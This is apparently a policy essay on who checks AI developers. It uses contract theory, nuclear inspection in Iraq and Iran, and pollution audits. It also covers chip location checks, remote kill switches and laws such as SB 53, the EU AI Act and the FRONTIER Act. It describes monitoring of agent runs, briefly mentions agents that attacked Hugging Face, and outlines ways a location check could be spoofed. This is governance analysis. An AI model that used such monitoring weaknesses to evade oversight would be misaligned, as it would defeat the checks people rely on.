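Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, found that control worked. In their experiment, workers chose an effort from 1 to 10, and the boss could raise the minimum to 2 or 3. Some people took part in a laboratory and others over the internet, and all played several rounds with different partners, seeing their earnings after each one. Raising the minimum increased effort in both settings, but more so over the internet, where players were further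 apart and more anonymous. The highest minimum earned bosses the most money, and they often chose it. But some workers, especially in the laboratory, rewarded a boss who didn't raise the minimum.

These experiments are about restricting people more than checking on them, because the boss always saw exactly how much effort the worker had made. A rule that developers must monitor all their runs resembles a minimum effort requirement, whereas an assessor who reads the logs is checking on the developer.

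In an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval, which Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer summarise, workers did a real task and the boss chose the probability of an audit. On balance, the threat of an audit made people work harder. Tighter monitoring also discouraged some workers, but only in pairs who had talked face to face for five minutes beforehand and then stayed together. If the same holds at an AI developer, an assessor who shares an office with engineers for four months may damage their goodwill more than a distant auditor who checks the same logs. The embedded assessor would also hear more from the engineers, so it isn't clear which of the two would find out more.

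Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer also cite a study by Kessler and Leider, in which workers held back effort only when the boss imposed control unilaterally and that control affected the two sides unequally. A monitoring rule that several developers agreed on might therefore cause less resentment than one an outsider imposed on a single company.

These experiments involve individuals playing for modest sums, while an AI company has lawyers, managers and competitors to worry about. The experiments are better evidence about the company's employees than about the company itself. In the original experiment, a boss could set a minimum amount of work but couldn't control how much people did beyond it. Similarly, a checker might force a developer to log every run and lose something it can't demand, such as an engineer's willingness to stay late to investigate an odd result that no rule covers.

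### When influence becomes domination

So far the test for control has been whether the developer could refuse to change anything and withstand the consequences. The philosopher Philip Pettit has a different standard, which is useful for assessing checkers who have power but rarely use it. In his book *Republicanism* (1997), one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interfering means deliberately making the other's choices worse, by removing an option or attaching a penalty to it. The interference is arbitrary if the first party can do it as it pleases, without having to consider the interests and opinions of those it affects.

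On this account, a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still dominated, because the master could start interfering at any time. For the same reason, an evaluator may have power over a developer even if all its reports have been fair. Whether it does depends on what would happen if it decided to write an unfair one.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that a power nobody is likely to use takes away little freedom. Their objection has some force for a company deciding whether to let in a particular evaluator, since the company wants to know how that evaluator will probably behave. Someone designing a system of checks for the next twenty years can't know who will run it, so they have more reason to care about what a bad evaluator could do.

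Whether the evaluator in the 64% example dominates the developer depends on how the regulator handles the evaluator's recommendations. If the regulator blocks releases whenever the evaluator recommends it and never asks for reasons, the evaluator can stop a release out of spite. If the regulator asks for evidence, hears the developer's side and lets a court review the result, the evaluator may have just as much influence when its recommendations are honest, but it can't act as it pleases.

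This also helps explain how power over one decision might spread to others. Suppose hospitals buy AI systems only from developers with a certificate from one particular evaluator, insurers demand the same certificate, and the regulator approves any developer that has it. The developer can't survive without the certificate, so if the evaluator may refuse it for any reason, the evaluator can bargain over anything. It could hint that an application would go more smoothly if the company dropped a product the evaluator disliked, or hired someone it approved of. The evaluator would then control products and hiring without anyone having given it authority over them.

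Suppose instead that the evaluator may refuse the certificate only if it finds unmonitored runs, and that a second evaluator can examine the same records. The developer still can't survive without the certificate, so it has to monitor its runs. But it can safely ignore the hint about the product, because the first evaluator has nothing to threaten it with. The first evaluator knows as much about the developer as it did in the earlier case, but has less discretion over what follows from its findings.

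A developer that fears outside control has good reason to ask who will act on a finding, on what grounds, and who can overturn the result. It has less reason to object to a precise check of a promise it has already made. A developer that can no longer break its promise unnoticed does lose some freedom, but other people also have a stake in whether the promise is kept. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in whether OpenAI ran the agents that attacked it. Pettit thought the victims of domination are ultimately always people, even when the immediate target is an organisation, so the people a developer puts at risk count at least as much as the company.

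Pettit's criterion also applies to the power that developers have over their evaluators in 2026. OpenAI could decline to invite an assessor back without having to justify the decision to anyone outside the company. On his account, that power would matter even if OpenAI never used it.

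## How verification can take the place of control

What outsiders learn about a developer can give them power over it, but being able to learn more can also reduce how much power they want. People often ask for a say in running a company because they can't prove whether it keeps its promises. If they could, many would settle for a contract. On this argument, a developer that fears outside control has a good reason to make its conduct easier to verify.

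### Why a power plant might buy a coal mine

The argument comes from economists who asked why one company would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that no contract covers everything. A publisher might contract with a printer for 5,000 copies of a book. If the book sells well and the contract doesn't mention a second printing, the owner of the press decides whether to print more. Grossman and Hart define ownership as the right to make the decisions that contracts leave open, which they call the residual right of control.

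Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two companies sign a long contract, but nobody can list in advance every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't rule it out. The mine's owner can now demand a high price for cleaner coal, because bringing it from another mine would be very expensive. If the power company had bought the mine at the start, it could order the mine's manager to dig cleaner coal and replace her if she refused.

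Buying the mine also has a drawback. A manager who owns her mine can try a cheaper way of running it and keep the profit. As an employee, she would need permission and the new owner could take part of the gain, so she would have less reason to look for such ideas. The new owner can't solve this by promising to interfere only when necessary. Grossman and Hart point out that residual rights are powers nobody could spell out in advance, so no court could enforce the promise.

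Contracts can have gaps because nobody foresaw a problem, as with the ash, or because no court could tell whether a party had kept a promise, such as a manager's promise to work hard. Verification can help make such promises enforceable, but it doesn't help with problems that nobody foresaw.

### A limit on training size

Suppose two rival developers agree that neither will use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a developer with 30,000 chips would reach the limit in about 96 days.

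If inspectors can count the chips and measure how heavily they are used, the developers can write the limit into an agreement, with a penalty large enough, given the chance of detection, to make cheating unprofitable. Neither company then needs a say in whom the other hires or what it trains below the limit. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects that verification could make rules for AI clear and enforceable without forcing companies or states to reveal their secrets. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, governments might refuse to restrict their own companies unless they can see that rival governments are doing the same.

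If nobody can measure how much computing a company uses, the penalty is useless, because nobody can show that the company deserves it. The more worried developer would then want to put its own managers in the other's data centre, with the power to stop a run, or to own the data centre itself.

An example in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) helps to show what would be lost by giving outsiders control. A chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to the yacht's one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will have to bargain with both the skipper and the customer afterwards. He expects a third of the 240, or 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef only has to bargain with the customer, because the skipper can be replaced. He then expects half of the 240, or 120, so he learns it.

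Suppose a developer could spend 130 on a method that would get an extra 240 of value from a training run within the limit. If it owns its data centre, it keeps all 240, so it develops the method. If its rival owns the data centre, the developer has to bargain for access after spending the money. It expects to get only 120 of the 240, so it doesn't develop the method, and the two companies together lose a gain of 110. A check that enforced the limit equally well for less than 110 would be cheaper than the change of ownership.

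Control may also help the rival less than it hopes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that without special tools, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing. A manager sent by the rival would have the same difficulty. She could forbid an oversized run but wouldn't necessarily know whether the engineers obeyed.

Grossman and Hart assume that owning a company gives the owner no extra information about it, because any audit an owner can order of a subsidiary is also possible when the subsidiary is a separate company. Control is therefore most useful to someone who can see a problem but couldn't prove it to a court. Someone who can't see the problem needs a way to inspect the company, such as an audit.

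Grossman and Hart acknowledge in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right itself. Unless a contract gives outsiders access, the owner decides who may look. OpenAI, for example, decided most requests from the embedded assessors of 2026 that went beyond the agreed access. An outsider may be able to check a developer with almost none of an owner's powers, but it still needs a right of access that the developer can't withdraw.

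### What no inspector can measure

A developer could put the monitoring claim into a contract fairly easily, because a checker can compare the number of monitored runs with the computing the chips delivered. But outsiders also want the developer's staff to respond sensibly when the monitor raises an alarm. "Acted with good judgement" is a poor contract term because no meter could verify it and experts would disagree about it in court.

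In his lecture, Hart describes the same problem in American private prisons. Governments write long contracts with prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care, work and education. But Hart, Shleifer and Vishny argued in 1997 that these contracts have important gaps on guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaking its contract, whereas a government that owns the prison can forbid it. Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent. The three economists thought the case for private maximum-security prisons was weak, though they supported using contractors for rubbish collection.

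Inspecting the kitchens more would not have solved the problem with the guards, and might have made it worse, since a company that can't save money on food has more reason to save it on staff. Counting chips and checking that logs are complete is more like inspecting a kitchen, while deciding whether to release a model that behaved oddly in tests is more like deciding when a guard may use force. People who worry mainly about the release decision will still want a veto, a seat on the board or public ownership, however good the checks on the logs become.

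Outsiders could also ask for control that begins only when something measurable happens. Hart describes Kaplan and Strömberg's study of contracts between start-ups and venture capitalists. Under these contracts, an investor may get control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and gives up most of its control rights if the company does very well. A developer could similarly agree that an outside body may halt its training if its verified use of computing passes the agreed limit. Verification would then help to transfer control, but only in circumstances the developer had accepted beforehand. A developer might well prefer this to a permanent outside manager.

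Hart also takes seriously an objection by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who showed that a clever contract could make people tell the truth about facts no court can verify. Suppose the mine's manager says her coal costs 80 to dig, but the power plant knows it costs 60. The plant can challenge her, and she must then pay a large fine. She is next offered 70 for the coal. If she accepts, she must have lied, because a mine with costs of 80 would lose money at that price. The plant then collects the fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine for a false challenge. The manager can foresee this, so she states the true cost at the start.

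If such contracts worked in practice, people would need ownership and verification much less. Hart knows of no real contract that uses the scheme, and concludes that people aren't as rational as it requires. Applying it to AI has a more basic problem, because it works only if the challenger already knows the true figure, and rivals usually don't know how much computing a developer has used.

### What nuclear inspectors may do

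After the Second World War, six European states put their coal and steel industries under a joint High Authority, partly to make another war between them impossible. Harack mentions both this arrangement and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, as precedents for keeping civilian technology out of military use. The High Authority had powers over production, while the IAEA mostly carries out checks and leaves each state to run its own reactors.

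The International Atomic Energy Agency's checks, known as safeguards, are meant to show that states without nuclear weapons aren't turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. Several bodies take part, and their powers differ greatly.

| Step | Who acts | What they may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The inspected state | Lists its nuclear material and facilities and supplies their designs | The state may leave something out |
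| Accounting | The state and the IAEA | The state records how much material it has and where it goes, and the IAEA compares the reports | Records can be false |
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors | Measure material, take samples, and fit seals and cameras | They can't seize material or close a plant, and the state may object to particular inspectors |
| Conclusion | IAEA staff | Judge whether the state has diverted any declared material | They can't punish anyone |
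| Report to the Board | The IAEA's director general reports, and a Board of 35 states votes | The Board can find a state in non-compliance, tell it to put things right and suspend some benefits of membership | It can't impose UN sanctions |
| Referral | The UN Security Council | Issues binding orders and imposes sanctions | Any of the five permanent members can veto them |

Three bodies share the four steps of power. The inspectors mostly gather information, the Board publishes findings and imposes modest consequences, and the Council can give orders.

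The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on a large scale without deciding how many reactors states build or who runs them. Its head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year and visited over 1,400 facilities. The agency had drawn conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

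This is considerable evidence against even the weak form of the control assumption, but it has two weaknesses. Most of these states probably don't want nuclear weapons, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what would happen if inspectors objected to something a state badly wanted to do. States can also resist pressure better than companies can.

### Inspectors with the power to destroy

Inspection in Iraq in the 1990s was very different. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a special commission to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and gave the IAEA the same job for its nuclear programme. The inspectors had the right to go anywhere and to remove or destroy banned weapons and the plants that made them. In 1996 they supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant. The Council made disarmament the condition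 for lifting its embargo on Iraqi oil. It never declared that Iraq had met the condition, and it ended the sanctions only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein's government.

Together, the inspections and the embargo came close to control over Iraq's weapons programmes. But the inspectors got their powers from a resolution that Iraq accepted after losing a war, not from their ability to observe. During the same years, IAEA inspectors in other countries measured uranium and fitted seals without the right to demolish anything. This contrast is strong evidence that the designer of an inspection system can separate the power to verify from the power to command.

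Combining them had a drawback. The CIA used inspection visits for its own purposes, as Coe and Vaynman describe, which gave Iraq a reason to obstruct even checks it could have passed. In December 1998 the inspectors left, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. The dispute shows that a large mandate doesn't guarantee access, but it had too many causes to show that inspectors without these powers would have lasted longer.

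### Inspection in Iran at the end of 2026

Iran's nuclear program is a good example of verification taking the place of pressure. In 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it didn't, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Under a 2015 agreement, Iran kept running its own plants but accepted limits that inspectors could check, and the Council suspended the sanctions.

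The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. President Trump objected, among other things, that the agreement didn't cover Iran's missiles and that some limits would expire. Verifying Iran's compliance couldn't resolve these objections, because they were about the terms themselves.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Referring the case to the Security Council took another vote, which the Board held only on 9 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and either can veto new measures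 in the Council. They couldn't stop the Council from hearing Grossi in October, because vetoes don't apply to votes on the agenda.

By late November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. In the most recent quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Before the 2025 attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* reports that inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they haven't been able to verify it since June 2025. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the bombing.

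The UN nuclear agency told its members in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, which is different from finding that it had, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) makes the same distinction, and Saddam Hussein's palaces show why it matters.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. They see the Board's referral as a way to show that safeguards are a legal duty. Iran blames the loss of information on the countries that bombed its facilities. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reports that Iran's ambassador told the Board that Iran would "not accept being bombed on the one hand" while others demanded details of its sites and materials.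 Iran says it is willing to resume inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

The IAEA Board made its original finding of non-compliance the day before the bombing began, over uranium traces it had been asking about for years. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman as saying that the alleged non-compliance stems from the attacks. Given the dates, that claim is wrong as it stands. The attacks do help explain why Iran now refuses access, because after two rounds of bombing it has reason to worry about telling anyone where its uranium is.

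Iran has also accused the IAEA of aiding the attackers. In Massoud (2025), *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*, Grossi rejects this and says nobody could believe that an agency report would trigger military action. This is a fair reply to the charge that the Board's finding caused the war, but it doesn't address whether the attackers used details that inspectors had gathered. Neither side has settled that question in public, and it is the more serious worry for anyone deciding how much to show a checker.

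Iran has kept the inspectors out for well over a year, and the agency has only been able to report this and ask to return. The agency therefore doesn't control Iran. Other governments have bombed the country and imposed sanctions on it, and they may have used the agency's findings to justify this, but they were able to act because they had aircraft and votes in the UN Security Council.

The war is also evidence against a simple version of the argument that verification can replace control. Inspectors were still working in Iran in June 2025, and were due to visit the new Isfahan plant on the day the bombing started, but this did not persuade Israel or the United States to rely on verification. Inspectors could measure the 60% uranium, but they couldn't establish what Iran would decide to do with it a year later. A government that fears a future decision may not be satisfied with any check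 on the present, just as someone who doubts an AI developer's judgement may not be satisfied with perfect logs.

### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

Iran is a single case in which war and diplomacy mattered at least as much as inspection. An experiment in Gujarat gives better evidence on whether more frequent inspection changes what people do. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who also reformed the state's private audits, studied visits by the state's own inspectors in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They arranged with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a treatment group of plants, and the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's summary.

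After the change, inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit plants in the treatment group and to cite them for breaking pollution standards. But Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that inspectors were no more likely to find extreme polluters, meaning plants with emissions five times the standard. Compliance in the treatment group rose only slightly.

The researchers think the extra inspections did so little because they went to the wrong plants. When inspectors could choose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The random visits often went to plants with smaller violations, and the regulator kept its costly penalties largely for extreme polluters. In the working paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group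 cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection.

Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment to build a model of how the regulator behaves. In their simulations, inspections reduced pollution three times as much when the regulator chose which plants to inspect as when the same number of inspections were assigned at random. The researchers didn't run that comparison directly, so the figure depends on the model. They also found that the regulator had poor information about how much plants polluted, and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

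These results suggest that seeing more does not automatically bring control. The regulator already had the power to punish, yet doubling the number of inspections changed little. Much of its influence over the plants depended on its judgement about where to look.

The Gujarat results also complicate the substitution argument, which is appealing partly because a clear rule and a mechanical check could replace someone's discretion over a developer. Inspectors in Gujarat achieved less when they had no discretion over whom to visit. Choosing whom to visit is a much narrower power than running the plant, but inspectors can still abuse it. Random selection prevents this but wastes visits on companies with little to hide.

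A body that checks AI developers might examine 300 random moments of machine time each month and 30 more chosen by its staff, who would record their reasons for each choice so that a second checker could look for bias. The random checks would show how common unmonitored runs are, and staff could use their own choices to examine, for example, a team that has just rented outside machines. Inspectors in Gujarat could guess which factories were dirty, but nobody yet knows whether inspectors of AI developers would guess as well, because there are few developers and hardly any past inspections to learn from.

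## Chips and laws that join checking to the power to stop

If every advanced chip reported its location, inspectors of AI developers could more easily decide where to look. A group of undeclared chips would appear on a list, and someone could go and ask what the chips were being used for.

American lawmakers want chips to report their location for another reason, smuggling. The United States restricts exports of the best AI chips to China, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times finding that $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips secretly reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and disappears.

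Critics worry that whoever can locate a chip will soon want to switch it off. Some hardware designs and some laws do combine the two powers.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The check uses a landmark, a server at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to return it signed with the chip's secret key, as in hardware attestation. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark.

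Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. A reply could arrive in little more than 3 milliseconds, though winding cables and network equipment usually add delay. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen. A reply in 40 milliseconds could come from either city, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur might have a slow connection.

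Delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so a smuggler can't pass the check by slowing the signal, though an honest owner with a poor network may fail it. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious checker would allow for 300 km per millisecond and accept a wider circle, of 1,500 km in the first example.

A smuggler would do better to copy the chip's secret key and have a machine near the landmark answer in its place. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) note that for a location check, the chip only has to prove its identity reliably, but that physically protecting the key makes the result much more trustworthy. They expect most checks to be precise only to the country. An owner who wants more privacy could delay the chip's replies so that they only just confirm the right region.

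Outsiders learn very little about a developer's research from a location check. It could help them test the claim that every agent run is monitored, because it might reveal machines that the developer left off its list. They would still have to find out who rented those machines and what ran on them.

### From a chip that reports to a chip that refuses

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors all data going in and out. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without giving the exact amount. If anyone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Nobody has built the full design, and its proponents think developing the security alone could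 take several years.

Because the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, it can also block the chip from working. To act as an off-switch, the processor needs a rule about when to block and a signal that the owner can't suppress. The owner controls the network cable and could keep a "stop" command from arriving, so the designers let the chip run only while it holds a current licence signed by some authority. When the licence expires, the chip stops. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

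How quickly the authority can stop a developer depends on how long each licence lasts. The developer in the earlier example has 30,000 chips and agreed to a limit of 10^26 calculations for training a model. If the authority renews a three-month licence and decides the next day to stop the developer, the chips can still do about 9 × 10^25 calculations before it expires, nearly enough to reach the limit. With a one-week licence, they could do only about 7 × 10^24. But a technical fault at the authority, or a quarrel with it, could then shut down a data centre within days.

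The authority could also license particular actions, such as very large training runs, and leave ordinary use alone.

| What the chip does | What this requires | Who gains direct power over its use |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its location | A protected key and landmark servers | Nobody |
| Reports on its computations | A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Nobody |
| Keeps its owner's promise for a fixed period | Rules that even the owner can't change before the period ends | Nobody, since the owner binds itself |
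| Obeys common rules | Signed updates to the rules | Whoever signs the updates |
| Runs only in permitted places | A reply from a nearby landmark | Whoever runs the landmarks |
| Runs only with a current licence | Regular renewals | Whoever issues the licences |

The fifth row shows how easily a location check can become an off-switch. If a chip stops working unless a landmark confirms its location, the landmark's operator can disable it by not answering. Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding the chip's identity from the landmark, or letting the chip accept confirmation from landmarks run by several states. They concede that an operator might defeat the first safeguard by ignoring every chip that doesn't identify itself.

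They argue that devices set up only for verification "would not give states any coercive power that they did not already have". This is true of formal powers, but better detection also makes a state's existing fines a stronger deterrent.

They acknowledge that in the enforcing version, whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the chips. To limit this, they would require several major states to sign any change. They also suggest a basic set of permissions, a kind of bill of rights, that would let small groups of chips and approved programs keep running without a licence. But nobody could reliably fix a mistake in those permissions later.

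Reporting and enforcement are hard to separate in this design because the same processor does both, using different software. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the processor might block the chip unless the owner installs an update about every three months. This would keep the security current, but an owner who bought a chip that only reports could receive an update that makes it enforce rules, and would have to install the update or lose the use of the chip.

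A checker who wants only information could use equipment that can't block anything. A network tap that copies traffic without being in its path can't stop a computation, whatever software the tap runs. A location program that the owner is free to remove can't stop one either. The owner could disconnect the tap or remove the program, but the reports would then stop and the checker would know to ask why.

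### Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

The American dispute is about location checks, but much of the argument has been about off-switches. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) summarises a bill introduced in May 2025 that would have the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in chips the company sold in China. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and in August it published a statement headed "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

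Nvidia mainly argued that hackers could also find a weakness built into a chip for a government's benefit. This is a strong argument against a secret off-switch, but a weaker one against a landmark that times a chip's signed replies, because that check doesn't let the landmark change what the chip does.

The bill's supporters replied that it mandates nothing of the kind. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund page campaigning for the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that could hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause means that the bill doesn't order chipmakers to install an off-switch, but it doesn't stop them from installing one voluntarily or stop a later law from requiring one.

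China's regulator asked whether location features could serve as back doors into secure systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. This worry is harder to settle, because a buyer in Beijing can't easily confirm that a chip has no hidden off-switch and so has to trust Nvidia, and perhaps the American government as well. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and letting experts take sample chips apart to see whether they match it.

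Nvidia has moved much closer to what the bill would require. In December 2025 it was preparing location software that customers could choose to install. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came days before Congress questioned Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about how its chips had reached China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

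By early December the bill was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). Eastland then reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to keep it in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century. According to Eastland, the measure would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad.

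TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply. Nvidia may not need a special one, because it could stop selling to a cloud company that can't account for its chips, and for many such companies that would be worse than a fine. Nvidia and the American government control the supply of chips, so a location check could give them control over a customer even without an off-switch in the chip.

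### Who may do what under each law

Laws can separate checking from stopping more precisely than chips can, because they specify who may do each. The table shows where six instruments fall on the four steps of power.

| Instrument | Knowing | Publishing | Attaching consequences | Ordering or forbidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A state office receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries | Developers publish their safety frameworks | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Nobody |
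| New York's RAISE Act | The state receives incident reports | Developers publish their safety frameworks | The attorney general can seek fines | Nobody |
| California's SB 813 | State-approved auditors, if a developer hires one | No duty to publish an audit | A court may consider an audit as evidence | Nobody |
| White House accord | An external auditor | No legal duty | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can demand information and evaluate models | Developers publish a summary of their training data | The Commission can fine developers | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
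| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Licensed verifiers have wide access | Developers publish redacted reports | Attorneys general can seek up to $1 million per violation per day | The commerce secretary can suspend a model, and courts can order compliance |

*California SB 53* (2025) relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments they make of the risks from using their models internally. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor every agent run but leaves one team's agents unmonitored for a month, the attorney general can seek a fine. But the law gives the state no right to enter the developer's offices to look for the lapse, so officials would probably hear of it only from the developer or a whistleblower.

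An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators dropped the audits from the enacted law, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and kept the assessments of internal use out of public view.

New York's RAISE Act, a similar transparency law, takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has used it yet. Illinois' legislature went further in 2026 by passing SB 315. The bill's main distinguishing feature, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, is that it requires independent third-party audits. This strengthens the first step, because an auditor can look for problems that the developer hasn't reported.

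California returned to audits in September 2026 with SB 813. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for outside assessments in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by 2028 how it will approve the auditors, called independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI system. If someone sues over harm an AI system caused, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

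The White House accord is even weaker as law. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that its terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which could matter a good deal if the company sells to the government.

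The European Union's AI Act sets out each power over general-purpose models in a separate article. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, and can ask for access to the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Although the Act calls this a request, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

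Because these powers are in separate articles, officials who can ask for a document must meet further conditions before they can withdraw the model. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the same institution asks the questions, judges the answers and decides what to do next. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell how readily the Commission will move from one article to the next.

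### Verifiers and the commerce secretary

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would separate the power to check developers from the power to stop them, and give the two powers to different people. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the bill in July 2026, and in September it was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill would require the largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

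The verifier would have much wider access than the assessors at OpenAI had in 2026. A developer would have to provide "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for the work. The developer could impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would have to report any serious limit on its access. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first.

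Suppose the verifier finds the team whose agents ran unmonitored for a month. It can recommend a correction, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must pass this opinion on to the government. If the developer promised monitoring in its published framework, it has also broken the bill's rule that developers must comply with their frameworks. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $30 million for thirty days, which is less than a week's revenue even for the smallest developer that has to hire a verifier. A court could also order the developer to comply.

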